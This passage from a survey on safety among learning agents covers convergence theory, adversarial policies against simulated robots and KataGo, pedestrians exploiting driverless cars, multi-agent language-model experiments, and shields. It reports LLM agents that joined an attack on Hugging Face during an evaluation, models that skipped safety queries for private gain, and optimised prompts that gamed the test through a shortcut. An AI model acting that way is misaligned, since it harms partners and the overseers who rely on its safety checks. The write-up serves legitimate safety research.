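If the ego agent holds its policy fixed, a single learning opponent faces a fixed environment, and a standard single-agent algorithm can settle on a policy. Two or more learning opponents are in a game with one another, and the ego agent's risk changes as their policies change. Whether they settle depends on their interests, the order in which they update and their learning rule. The same applies when the ego agent is also learning.

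*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) analyses two players who take turns choosing their best response. With a finite number of actions, play must eventually either stop or cycle. If the players have identical payoffs, each change raises the payoff they share, so play cannot cycle and always stops at an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, where the players' goals are opposed, play can cycle, and it can stop only at a *pure* equilibrium, one in which neither player randomises. By the paper's formula, when each player has ten actions, only about one random zero-sum game in 9,000 has a pure equilibrium. In all the others, play cycles forever.

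Turn-taking therefore solved the transmitters' problem because both wanted to use the same shared room under the limit, but it does not always work. With more than two players, the order in which they take turns also matters. Karelas and colleagues report earlier findings that in large random games, a fixed rotation rarely reaches a pure equilibrium even if one exists, whereas a random order usually does when there are many players. With two players, fixed and random orders are equally likely to reach one, according to *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021).

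Real learning algorithms rarely switch immediately to a best response, but the simplified model still seems informative. Karelas and colleagues cite simulations in which a game's best-response cycles predicted whether reinforcement learning and several other learning rules would converge.

Smaller learning steps do not always prevent cycling either. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of learning rules in continuous time, where the steps are infinitely small. These rules have *no regret*, which means that in the long run a player does at least as well on average as it would have done with the best fixed strategy against the same sequence of opponents' behaviour. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting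 point again and again, so the players' current strategies do not converge to equilibrium even though their average strategies do.

This difference can be large for a safety limit. Suppose a courier takes one of two roads and a robber waits on one of them. At equilibrium, each chooses at random and the courier is robbed half the time. If both instead learn by the *replicator dynamics*, one of the rules the theorem covers, and start with a 90 percent preference for the same road, the probability of a robbery swings between 0.82 and 0.18 and averages 0.5. It would stay within a limit of 0.6 on the long-run average but repeatedly exceed the same limit on individual trips. Mertikopoulos and colleagues stress that an analysis based on regret cannot distinguish a system that settles from one that cycles.

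Some other learning rules do converge in two-player zero-sum games, but nobody knows a practical rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games no learning rule can converge to the equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) qualify this result in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. The 2022 proof uses a demanding standard of convergence and an unusual game in which numerical coincidences give the players extra best responses. In games without such coincidences, some rules do converge, such as picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it.

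Calculating even one step of that rule is as hard as finding the equilibrium itself. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges must be hard to compute at each step, unless finding equilibria turns out to be easy. They give reasons to expect that proving this will be difficult. The known convergence guarantees for practical rules mainly cover special classes of games, such as potential games.

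A learning rule that fails in some games can still succeed in most. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many players relative to the number of actions each has, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. None of these general results includes safety constraints. Adding constraints cannot make the general problem easier, because every ordinary game is also a constrained game with budgets too loose to matter.

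If the learners belong to one team, a designer can also limit how fast their policies change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, prove an upper bound on how much the transition probabilities an agent faces can change, and this bound shrinks when the others' joint policy changes less. They describe a trade-off in which a tight limit keeps each agent's environment stable but slows learning.

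*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) shows that cooperating agents can all update at once and keep a guarantee that performance will not get worse, provided that training limits the sum of their policy changes. The more agents there are, the less each may change. In experiments on simulated battles, the best limit for each agent depended strongly on the number of agents. The guarantee covers reward rather than safety costs. It also requires control over every learner, which a driverless car lacks because it cannot slow down the learning of the drivers around it.

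### Others that are replaced

When one agent replaces another, the change in policy can be as large as the difference between any two policies. Suppose two transmitters have settled on transmission probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a new device with a probability of 0.3 replaces the second one. The overload probability rises from 0.04 to 0.12.

The convergence results above assume that the same players stay in the game. If players are replaced, whether the ego agent's risk settles depends on who arrives. At a junction where every encounter involves a new driver, the risk per crossing is steady as long as the mix of drivers is steady. Suppose 95 percent of drivers yield 99 times out of 100 and the rest yield 90 times out of 100. With the earlier collision probability of 0.1 when a driver does not yield, the average risk is about 0.0015, within the budget of 0.002. If the share of drivers who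 yield less often rises to 30 percent, the risk becomes 0.0037. No driver has changed policy, so waiting for drivers to finish learning will not reduce the risk. The risk can also rise and fall in a regular cycle without any learning, for instance if lorries use the road at night and commuters use it by day.

A theorem about abrupt change shows why replacement is hard in the worst case. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that repeats a task with a partner whose policy changes in an unknown way. The agent knows the rules of the environment and sees the partner's policy after each episode. Its average regret over $T$ episodes can shrink towards zero if the partner's largest change between episodes is of order $T^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 0$.

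Even then, learning can be slow. Halving the bound on regret per episode takes about five times as many episodes when $\alpha$ is 1, and about 25 times as many when $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the partner's changes do not shrink at all, no efficient algorithm can achieve the same goal in the worst case, assuming that a well-known problem of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data is as hard as researchers believe. The task is easier when an agent meets one of a few familiar types, such as a robot football team that switches between set formations.

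### Others that respond to the ego agent

The transmitters' cycle would stop if either of them kept its policy fixed. If the first stayed at 0.1, the second would rise to 0.4 and stay there, with an overload probability of 0.04. The cycle continues because each responds to the other's last move, becoming bolder after the other has been cautious and more cautious after the other has been bold.

Such responses can also settle, with the more cautious agent giving way as it did at the junction. Suppose the ego transmitter still accepts an overload probability of 0.04, while the other accepts 0.08, and they take turns. The ego transmitter raises its transmission probability to 0.4. The other can then double its own from 0.1 to 0.2, which raises the overload probability to 0.08. The ego transmitter halves its transmission probability to bring the overload probability back to 0.04, and the other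 doubles its own again. This continues until the other transmits in every slot and the ego transmitter in only 4 percent of them. The overload probability ends within the ego transmitter's limit, but it exceeded that limit each time the other used the room left by the ego transmitter to transmit more often.

An agent that relies on regret may overlook the effects of its own behaviour. Regret compares the agent's results with those of a fixed policy, assuming that the others would have behaved the same way. Suppose a driverless car always waits, and local drivers therefore stop yielding to it. Given that the drivers do not yield, waiting looks like the right choice. The drivers might have kept yielding if the car had crossed from the start, but regret does not account for that possibility. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues therefore describe the standard definition as inadequate against an opponent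 that adapts to the agent, and researchers have proposed several replacements.

Low regret can still be useful if the others' responses can do only limited damage. Radanovic and colleagues study shared-reward tasks in which the agent has a policy that keeps the harm from a partner's poor policy within known limits. In these tasks, an agent whose average regret approaches zero secures a fixed fraction of the best possible joint reward over sufficiently many long episodes, even if its partner is adapting to it. One version of their algorithm changes its policy gradually, because a human partner might react badly to sudden changes. Neither the reward guarantee nor the gradual changes limit the probability of an accident.

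It is hard to tell whether drivers are responding to the car or changing for other reasons. Sun and colleagues split the shift in an agent's transitions into a part caused by its own policy update and a part caused by the others' updates. The second part includes both a driver who stops yielding because the car always waits and one who picked up the habit elsewhere. The car can learn more by holding its policy steady for a while. If the drivers' behaviour keeps changing long after they have had time to get used to that policy, the cause probably lies elsewhere. If their behaviour settles, the car still cannot tell whether they were reacting to it or had simply finished learning. To find out, it would have to change its policy and see whether they change theirs, which means taking a risk it cannot yet calculate. Some methods are instead designed to correct the car's predictions for its own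 influence.

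## Evidence from systems that met changed behaviour

The junction and transmitter examples are invented, with numbers chosen for convenience. The best measurements of trained systems come from games, because a researcher can freeze one agent's policy, change only the opponent and count how often the frozen agent loses. There is much less evidence from roads, and the evidence from language models is recent.

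### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained for contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The robots had learned by *self-play*, in which agents practise against copies or earlier versions of themselves and their training partners. Gleave and colleagues froze the policy of one robot, the victim, and trained a new opponent, which they call an *adversarial policy*, to beat it. Because the victim's policy was fixed, a standard single-agent algorithm could train the opponent. The opponent could see how the victim acted but not the inside of the victim's neural network.

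In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner failed 47 percent of the time against a normal blocker and 86 percent of the time against an adversarial one. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up. It had trained for less than 3 percent as many time steps as the runner.

To find out why the adversarial blocker won, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78 percent of the time, but it beat the adversarial blocker 99 percent of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning because the sight of its body led the runner's network to choose bad movements, not because it got in the way.

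Strange behaviour was not enough to cause this. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of the running and sumo contests, although they won 30 to 50 percent of the penalty contests. Most victims could cope with unfamiliar behaviour, but not with behaviour optimised against them. An adversarial policy shows that a damaging behaviour exists and how much training it takes to find it. It gives little evidence of how often an ordinary opponent would behave the same way by chance.

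The attack also had limits. In sumo, a wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88 percent of its attempts to tackle the kneeling adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 percent of the time, less often than ordinary trained opponents did.

When Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against its adversary, it learned to beat that adversary. They then repeated the attack and found a new adversary that beat the retrained victim by physically obstructing it. They suggest that several rounds of such training might protect against a range of adversaries. Later researchers tested this idea on a much stronger victim.

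### The Go program KataGo

The simulated robots played worse than humans would, so poor training might have explained their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, ruled this out by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses each move by combining a neural network's judgement with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. By a later estimate, KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

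The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass when passing might change the result, and ran the attack again.

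The second adversary exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring before KataGo defends it. This *cyclic attack* won 95.7 percent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it still won 72 percent at 10 million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

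KataGo beats professionals, both adversaries beat KataGo, and human amateurs can beat both adversaries, so no ranking by general strength can predict all three results. KataGo's record against strong players was accurate, but it did not apply to a generally weak opponent that exploited a specific flaw in KataGo's play.

These win rates also put a lower bound on KataGo's *exploitability*, which is how far an agent's result falls below the best it could guarantee when its opponent plays best against it. If two players swap colours between games, a perfect player wins at least half of them against anyone. The cyclic adversary won 97 percent of its games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability in that setting is at least 47 percentage points. Go is too large for anyone to calculate the exact figure.

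In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an article about later attacks on KataGo, the program's developer, David Wu, gave a plausible explanation of why millions of games of self-play had not exposed the problem. Ring-shaped groups rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, so it has little data on them, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also vary widely in size, in the space inside and in the stones around them, and an adversary needs to find only one kind that KataGo misjudges.

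### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers began adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the program trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained until it could beat the improved program or ran out of its computing budget. For the third defence, the researchers built a new Go program to test whether the convolutional network that KataGo then used caused the weakness. The new program used a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than a convolutional network can.

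| Defence | New adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions added to training, network of May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, network of December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, network of December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, network of December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same, network of May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
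| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from the research institute FAR.AI's own version of *Beyond the Board*, and the other figures come from Tseng and colleagues. The table can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the defenders had different amounts of search. The vision transformer was also weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search.

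All three defences worked much better against the old attack than against new ones. KataGo's adversarially trained networks defended well against the original cyclic adversary. The vision transformer had no special training against that adversary, yet lost only 2.5 percent of games to it at 512 visits. A developer who had tested only the known attack might have thought the problem was solved.

The "gift" attack exploits a rule that forbids players from repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones that it expects to win back, but the rule blocks the recapture. According to Wu, the network has not learned this exception because the rule rarely affects the result in similar shapes. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

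The nine-round defence did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary, using less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute, won 81 percent of games against a defender with 512 visits, but its progress stalled at a 4 percent win rate against one with 4,096 visits. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. For a driverless car, this would mean training against many kinds of driver, with no way of knowing when the collection is complete.

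Changes to the network's design may help too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network with both transformer and conventional blocks defended better against the cyclic adversary than one with conventional blocks alone. This test used an existing adversary, though, and the harder test is whether a new one can beat the improved network.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because a vision transformer had it too. An agent that meets only opponents like itself has little reason to explore positions that neither would choose. *GARIP* (2026) compared several forms of self-play in small games by freezing each finished policy and training a new opponent to beat it. Its own method ties the policy to a reference that moves as a running average. In the two-player Coin Game, this method had an estimated exploitability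 of about −11, compared with about +8 for a method with a fixed reference (lower is better). Where plain self-play did not fall into cycles, however, it was the hardest to exploit, and new opponents beat it only 25 percent of the time.

KataGo has since gained a major new network based on transformers, which plays significantly better, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis. The published win rates are all for older networks, so they do not show how easily a new adversary could beat this one. The vision transformer's 78 percent loss rate is a reason not to assume that the new design is safe, although Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might solve the problem.

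Human players can also adapt to KataGo, but their success differs from that of an adversarial policy. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, studied KataGo for months and then beat it by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes calm, territorial play in the deciding game. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with the handicap. Three games with a head start are little evidence of how exploitable KataGo is. Shin's win also doesn't show the odd ranking seen with the adversarial policy, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

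### Pedestrians and driverless cars

Pedestrians may learn to take advantage of driverless cars without anyone training them to do so. The researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed this possibility with a game he calls "crosswalk chicken". A pedestrian and a car approach a crossing. Each benefits from going first, but a collision would harm both. The pedestrian can't be sure that a human driver will stop, because the driver might be looking at a phone or expecting the pedestrian to wait.

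A car that reliably yields removes this uncertainty. Suppose a pedestrian in a hurry will accept a one-in-a-million risk of being hit. The pedestrian waits if human drivers would hit someone in one of every 100,000 such crossings, but walks out if driverless cars would do so in one of every 10 million. Pedestrians could become bold enough to cross even without the right of way, according to Scientific American's account of the argument. UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, says one likely drawback is that an always cautious car slows traffic for everybody.

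Slower traffic is not in itself a safety failure, and a car that always yields may still be safer than a human driver. But a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop. If pedestrians who used to step out 30 metres ahead of cars start stepping out at 10 metres, the car will hit some of them even though it brakes every time, and a speed that was once safe near a crossing will have become dangerous.

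Fleet Management Weekly's *Will pedestrians cyclists bully self driving cars* points out that Millard-Ball's scenarios include suburbs with little traffic, where people and driverless cars might share the road comfortably, so he did not predict that pedestrians would take over every street. His argument assumes that people become bolder when risk falls. Hulse, in *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, notes that researchers dispute theories of this kind. She adds that cars programmed always to yield would probably make pedestrians safer but would not be practical.

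Game theory can show why people might change their behaviour, but not how many will or how soon. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) made an early attempt to measure this in *Ghost Driver*. They hid a driver in a car-seat costume, so that the car appeared to drive itself, and observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The method captures natural reactions to a car that seems to have no driver. But most people at the time would have been seeing such a car for the first time, and adaptation takes repeated encounters.

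The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in augmented reality, in which runners were much more likely than walkers to take risks when crossing in front of an automated car. The study had 24 participants and used a life-sized virtual car, according to Carveth's *Self-Driving Cars Weren't Built With Runners in Mind. That Could Be Dangerous*. A safety margin based on walkers may therefore be wrong for runners, so the risk may change when the mix of people the car meets changes. The experiment does not show that people become bolder as they get used to driverless cars, and participants may take risks with a virtual car that they would not take with a real one.

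Some reports describe people learning to exploit driverless taxis where they already operate. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, a newsletter article, claims that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that these cars will not insist on their right of way. This fits Millard-Ball's argument, but the evidence is anecdotal and the article gives no rate. In interviews, residents of US cities with driverless cars have described cutting the cars off and crossing recklessly in front of them, but their most common reactions included being more cautious and letting the car pass. People may also act differently at a crossing than they say in interviews.

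A convincing test would record how far away oncoming cars are when people step out, at the same crossings over months or years. It would need to cover both driverless and human-driven cars, since people might become bolder around both for some unrelated reason. If the distances shrank only for driverless cars, and shrank most where people met them often, that would be good evidence of adaptation. The current evidence makes adaptation plausible but doesn't provide an estimate that a designer could include in a safety budget.

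### Language-model agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI language-model agents had exchanged messages and joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident does not show that an agent working alone would have acted differently. Testing that would require running single agents on the same task.

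*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports controlled experiments on the narrower question of whether an agent will make a sacrifice to protect another agent from a danger. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the problem that people may put in too little effort when it is burdensome, hard to observe, and mostly benefits someone else.

In the main version of the game, two agents each have a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent first either answers an easy question for a private reward or pays for a *query* that reveals the other's unsafe option. An agent that made a query can then post a warning. Finally, each agent chooses from its own list, and the team succeeds if both pick the most valuable safe option.

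An agent earns 0.35 points for answering the easy question correctly, 0.15 for the right final choice and 0.50 if the team succeeds. Making a query normally subtracts 0.10. If both agents make queries and use the warnings correctly, each gets 0.55 points, whereas if both answer the easy question, each gets 0.35.

Raising the penalty for a query creates a conflict of interest between the agents. Both score higher when both make queries than when neither does, as long as the penalty is below 0.30 points. But if one agent can count on the other's warning, skipping its own query gains it 0.35 points from the easy question and loses it the team reward of 0.50. Skipping therefore raises that agent's score once the penalty exceeds 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.30, each agent has an incentive to leave the query to the other, although both would do worse if neither made one.

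OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made a query 98.9 percent of the time at a price of 0.15, 70 percent at 0.30 and 4.4 percent at 0.40, so it kept helping well past the point where a purely selfish agent would have stopped. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made a query 100 percent of the time when queries were free but only 13.3 percent at 0.40, and team success fell from 93.3 percent to zero. The price affects whether the other agent sends a warning, but not which options are unsafe. An agent that relies on warnings therefore becomes less safe when its partner's incentives change.

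Some results are harder to interpret. Unsafe choices by Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, rose from 14.4 to 36.7 percent as the price went from zero to 0.40. But the share of its replies in a valid format fell from 72.2 to 3.3 percent over the same range, so part of the rise in unsafe choices may come from a failure to follow the game's format rather than a reluctance to help. The tests also ran only three batches of 15 episodes at each price.

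A second experiment isolated the incentive by replacing the partner with a fixed script. Malenfant varied the query price and the tested agent's share of the team reward. With these payoffs, the agent gains from querying when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the price, or 0.45 at the normal price. Each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried just below this threshold and always queried just above it. Across nine prices, the share at which it began querying differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted share.

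Other models did not follow their private incentives so closely. In the scripted test, Anthropic's Fable 5 made a query in 97.9 percent of the cases where querying cost it more than it gained, although it could work out the payoffs correctly. Some of its stated reasons put the other agent's safety first. But in the full game, Fable's query rate was 55.6 percent when queries were free and only 5.6 percent at a price of 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any price. The two tests differ in more than the partner, so the partner may not be the cause of the lower rates. Still, a developer who had seen only the scripted test would have badly overestimated how often Fable would help in the full game.

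Malenfant also tested GEPA, an optimisation method in which each model reviews its past attempts and scores and rewrites its own prompt. In the original game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, although the models were not told this. Muse learned to skip that option and take the one with the next highest value. Its team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent.

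When Malenfant froze these prompts and made the unsafe option independent of the visible values, team success fell to 12.5 percent. When the lowest-value option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. Without the optimised prompts, Muse succeeded 89.1 percent of the time in the first version and 100 percent in the second, so the game had not become too hard. This is indirect evidence about opponents, because the task changed rather than another agent's behaviour. But an agent could learn a similar shortcut from its partners' habits, and would then fail in the same way if those habits changed.

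Claude Opus 4.8 produced three optimised prompts that all reached 100 percent team success in the original game. One led to a query every time, and its success rate stayed at 100 percent after the changes. The other two hardly ever led to a query, and their success rates fell to 12.5 percent and then to zero, as Muse's had. The query rate, unlike the team's score in the original game, distinguished the reliable prompt from the other two.

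Malenfant's proposed remedy, CREDIT, trains prompts on sets of cases that look identical but whose hidden unsafe options differ, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. With the resulting prompts, agents running on five models kept making queries in all three versions of the game. Muse and Claude Opus 4.8 then performed at or near the maximum on the whole task, but the three smaller open-weight models often failed to use the warnings they received.

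## Protection against the worst the others could do

A designer can require the ego agent to stay safe whatever the others do. The set of dangerous states then depends only on the actions physically available to the others, not on their policies. The designer can therefore work out that set once, and it stays correct however the others learn.

### The Isaacs equation

The calculation treats safety as a game in which the ego agent tries to avoid failure and everyone else tries to cause it. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of such games in the 1950s, and its central equation bears his name. For agents that move in steps, it is

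$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{a}\, \min_{b}\, V\big(f(x,a,b)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, and $f(x,a,b)$ is the next state if the ego agent takes action $a$ and the others take $b$. The function $g(x)$ is the safety margin at $x$, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the ego agent will face from $x$ onwards if it acts to maximize that margin and the others act to minimize it.

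The inner minimum picks the others' most harmful response to each of the ego agent's actions, and the maximum picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The others choose after seeing the ego agent's action, which is a cautious assumption if everyone really moves at once. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the present and future margins, because later safety does not undo a collision. Without a discount factor, a failure at step 100 counts as much as one now.

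Suppose a robot and a forklift share a warehouse aisle with six cells in a row. An alcove beside cell 1 is too small for the forklift to enter. The forklift is always further along the aisle than the robot. At each step the robot moves one cell or stays, and then the forklift moves up to two cells. The margin $g$ is the number of cells from the robot to the forklift, where 0 means a collision. The margin is 10 in the alcove, and the robot can stay there forever. A state is safe if $V$ is above zero.

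From cell 1 the robot can always step into the alcove, so $V$ is simply the present distance. The other values follow from these. With the robot in cell 3 and the forklift in cell 6, for example, the robot has three options:

- If it moves left to cell 2, the forklift's worst reply is to drive to cell 4, where $V$ is 1.
- If it stays, the forklift drives to cell 4, where $V$ is 0.
- If it moves right to cell 4, the forklift hits it at once, so the value is 0.

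The best of these is 1 and the present margin is 3, so the smaller is 1. The same steps give the whole table.

| Robot's cell | Forklift in 2 | Forklift in 3 | Forklift in 4 | Forklift in 5 | Forklift in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The *safe set* contains the 9 of 15 positions in which the forklift is at least twice as far from the alcove as the robot. When the robot is in cell 3 and the forklift is in cell 5, they are still two cells apart, but the forklift can catch the robot within two steps whatever the robot does.

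*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses a yes-or-no version of this calculation to test whether a computer network can withstand an attacker. The calculation starts by marking the failure states. Each round then marks every state from which the attacker can move into the marked set, and every state from which the defender cannot avoid moving into it. In the aisle, the first round marks the four positions where the forklift is next to the robot and the alcove is out of reach, the second marks two more, and the third finds nothing new. In a finite game where the players take turns and see everything, one side can always force its result, so a marked state proves that no policy can guarantee safety from there.

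The number of states grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten robots on a grid of 100 cells have up to $10^{20}$ joint positions, so exact calculation is practical only for small problems or simplified models.

### From a safe set to a shield

A shield permits an action if the next state will be in the safe set whatever the others do. When the robot is in cell 2 and the forklift is in cell 6, the robot may move left or stay. The shield forbids moving right because the forklift could then reach cell 4 with the robot in cell 3, and $V$ is 0 in that state.

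This shield allows no risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that builds shields with a risk threshold $\delta$, for games that combine chance with adversaries. For each action, the software calculates the probability of an eventual failure if the ego agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can, while the adversaries behave as dangerously as they can. The new shield permits the action if this probability is at most $\delta$. It can replace an unsafe choice, as before, or act as a *pre-shield*, which removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

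If every action exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield permits only the least risky one. For the car with a lorry close behind it, the least risky action is to wait.

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Ten actions that each carry a 5 percent chance of failure give a total risk of about 40 percent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the shield track a remaining risk budget. The worst-case expected budget after each step may not exceed the budget before it. Suppose the agent starts with 0.05 and takes an action that fails at once with a probability of up to 0.03. A failure uses a full unit of budget, so the agent can carry forward at most $y$, where $0.03 + 0.97y = 0.05$, which leaves about 0.021 for the rest of the run.

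Their shield also doesn't require the designer to know the transition probabilities. It estimates each one from samples, puts a confidence interval around it, and plans for the most harmful values within the intervals. Suppose a driver has yielded in all 100 recorded crossings. A simple estimate of the probability of not yielding is zero, but the 95 percent interval runs up to 3.6 percent. The worst-case risk of crossing is therefore 0.0036, above the junction's budget of 0.002. If the driver has yielded in all 200 of 200 crossings, the upper limit is 1.8 percent and the car may cross.

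Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits meets the risk limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the intervals. If the shield is calculated exactly, it also permits every policy that is safe for all values in the intervals. They tested it on two versions each of a streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. A shield based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level with small or moderate samples, while their robust shield met it throughout. The robust shield earned less reward when data were scarce, and in one Pacman task the smallest samples left intervals too wide for any shield to meet the limit.

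The proof allows the probabilities to change at every step, as long as they stay within their intervals. It therefore covers a driver whose probability of yielding varies between 99 and 100 percent, but not one whose probability drops to 90 percent. Samples collected before the drop can't be used to detect it.

### Learning against an adversarial policy

The shields above need a model of what can happen, or at least samples collected beforehand. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, study an ego agent that has to learn the dynamics while an adversary influences them. They write safety as a score to keep high instead of a cost to keep low. If $\bar{\pi}$ is the adversary's policy, $J_r$ the ego agent's expected reward and $J_u$ its expected safety score, the problem is

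$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\bar{\pi}} J_r(\pi, \bar{\pi}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\bar{\pi}} J_u(\pi, \bar{\pi}) \ge b$$

The usual Lagrangian method, which gives safety a weight and trains on a single combined score, fails because the two minima are separate. Suppose a car has a bold plan for merging into a lane. If the driver alongside blocks it, the car earns a reward of 2 and a safety score of 10. If the driver squeezes past, the reward is 8 and the safety score is 4. The safety score must be at least 5, so the bold plan is unsafe. A careful plan earns a reward of 5 and a safety score of 6 whatever the driver does.

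With a weight of 1, the bold plan has a combined score of 12 against either response and the careful plan has 11, so the Lagrangian method chooses the unsafe plan. The bold plan's worst reward and worst safety score add up to only 6, but they come from different responses, and an adversary minimizing the combined score can choose only one response. In an ordinary constrained MDP, *strong duality* guarantees that with the right weight the combined problem has the same best value as the constrained one. With an adversary, strong duality can fail, so adjusting the weight may never lead to the right policy.

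Ganguly and colleagues replace the weighted score with a penalty that applies only to shortfalls:

$$J_r(\pi,\bar{\pi}) - \lambda \max\{0,\; b - J_u(\pi,\bar{\pi})\}$$

With $\lambda = 30$, the bold plan's worst result is $8 - 30 = -22$, while the careful plan still gets 5. Safety beyond the requirement adds nothing to a plan's result, so the adversary can no longer make an unsafe plan look good by offering extra safety elsewhere.

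Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, repeats four steps in each episode:

1. The ego agent and the adversary play out an episode with their current policies, and the algorithm records what happened.
2. It fits a model of the dynamics, using the disagreement between several neural networks to measure how uncertain the model is.
3. It chooses the ego agent's policy by maximising the penalised reward against the worst adversary, using the most favourable dynamics that are consistent with the data. This optimism encourages the agent to explore.
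4. It chooses the adversary's policy to do as much damage as possible to that new policy, now using the least favourable dynamics consistent with the data.

The imagined dynamics in the last two steps are the "hallucinations" in the algorithm's full name, Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning. They move closer to the real dynamics as data accumulate.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how smooth and learnable the dynamics are, both the regret and the total safety shortfall grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode approach zero. Safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones in the total shortfall. But the bounds on both quantities contain a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. If that factor doubles with each extra step, it is about a thousand times larger for 20-step episodes than for 10-step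 ones.

The guarantee also permits violations during training. They are likely early on because the algorithm estimates both the ego agent's reward and its safety optimistically. The total includes only shortfalls against the adversary policies that the algorithm selected, which may not be the most dangerous ones. The method therefore suits a simulator, where a designer can control the adversary and a crash does no harm.

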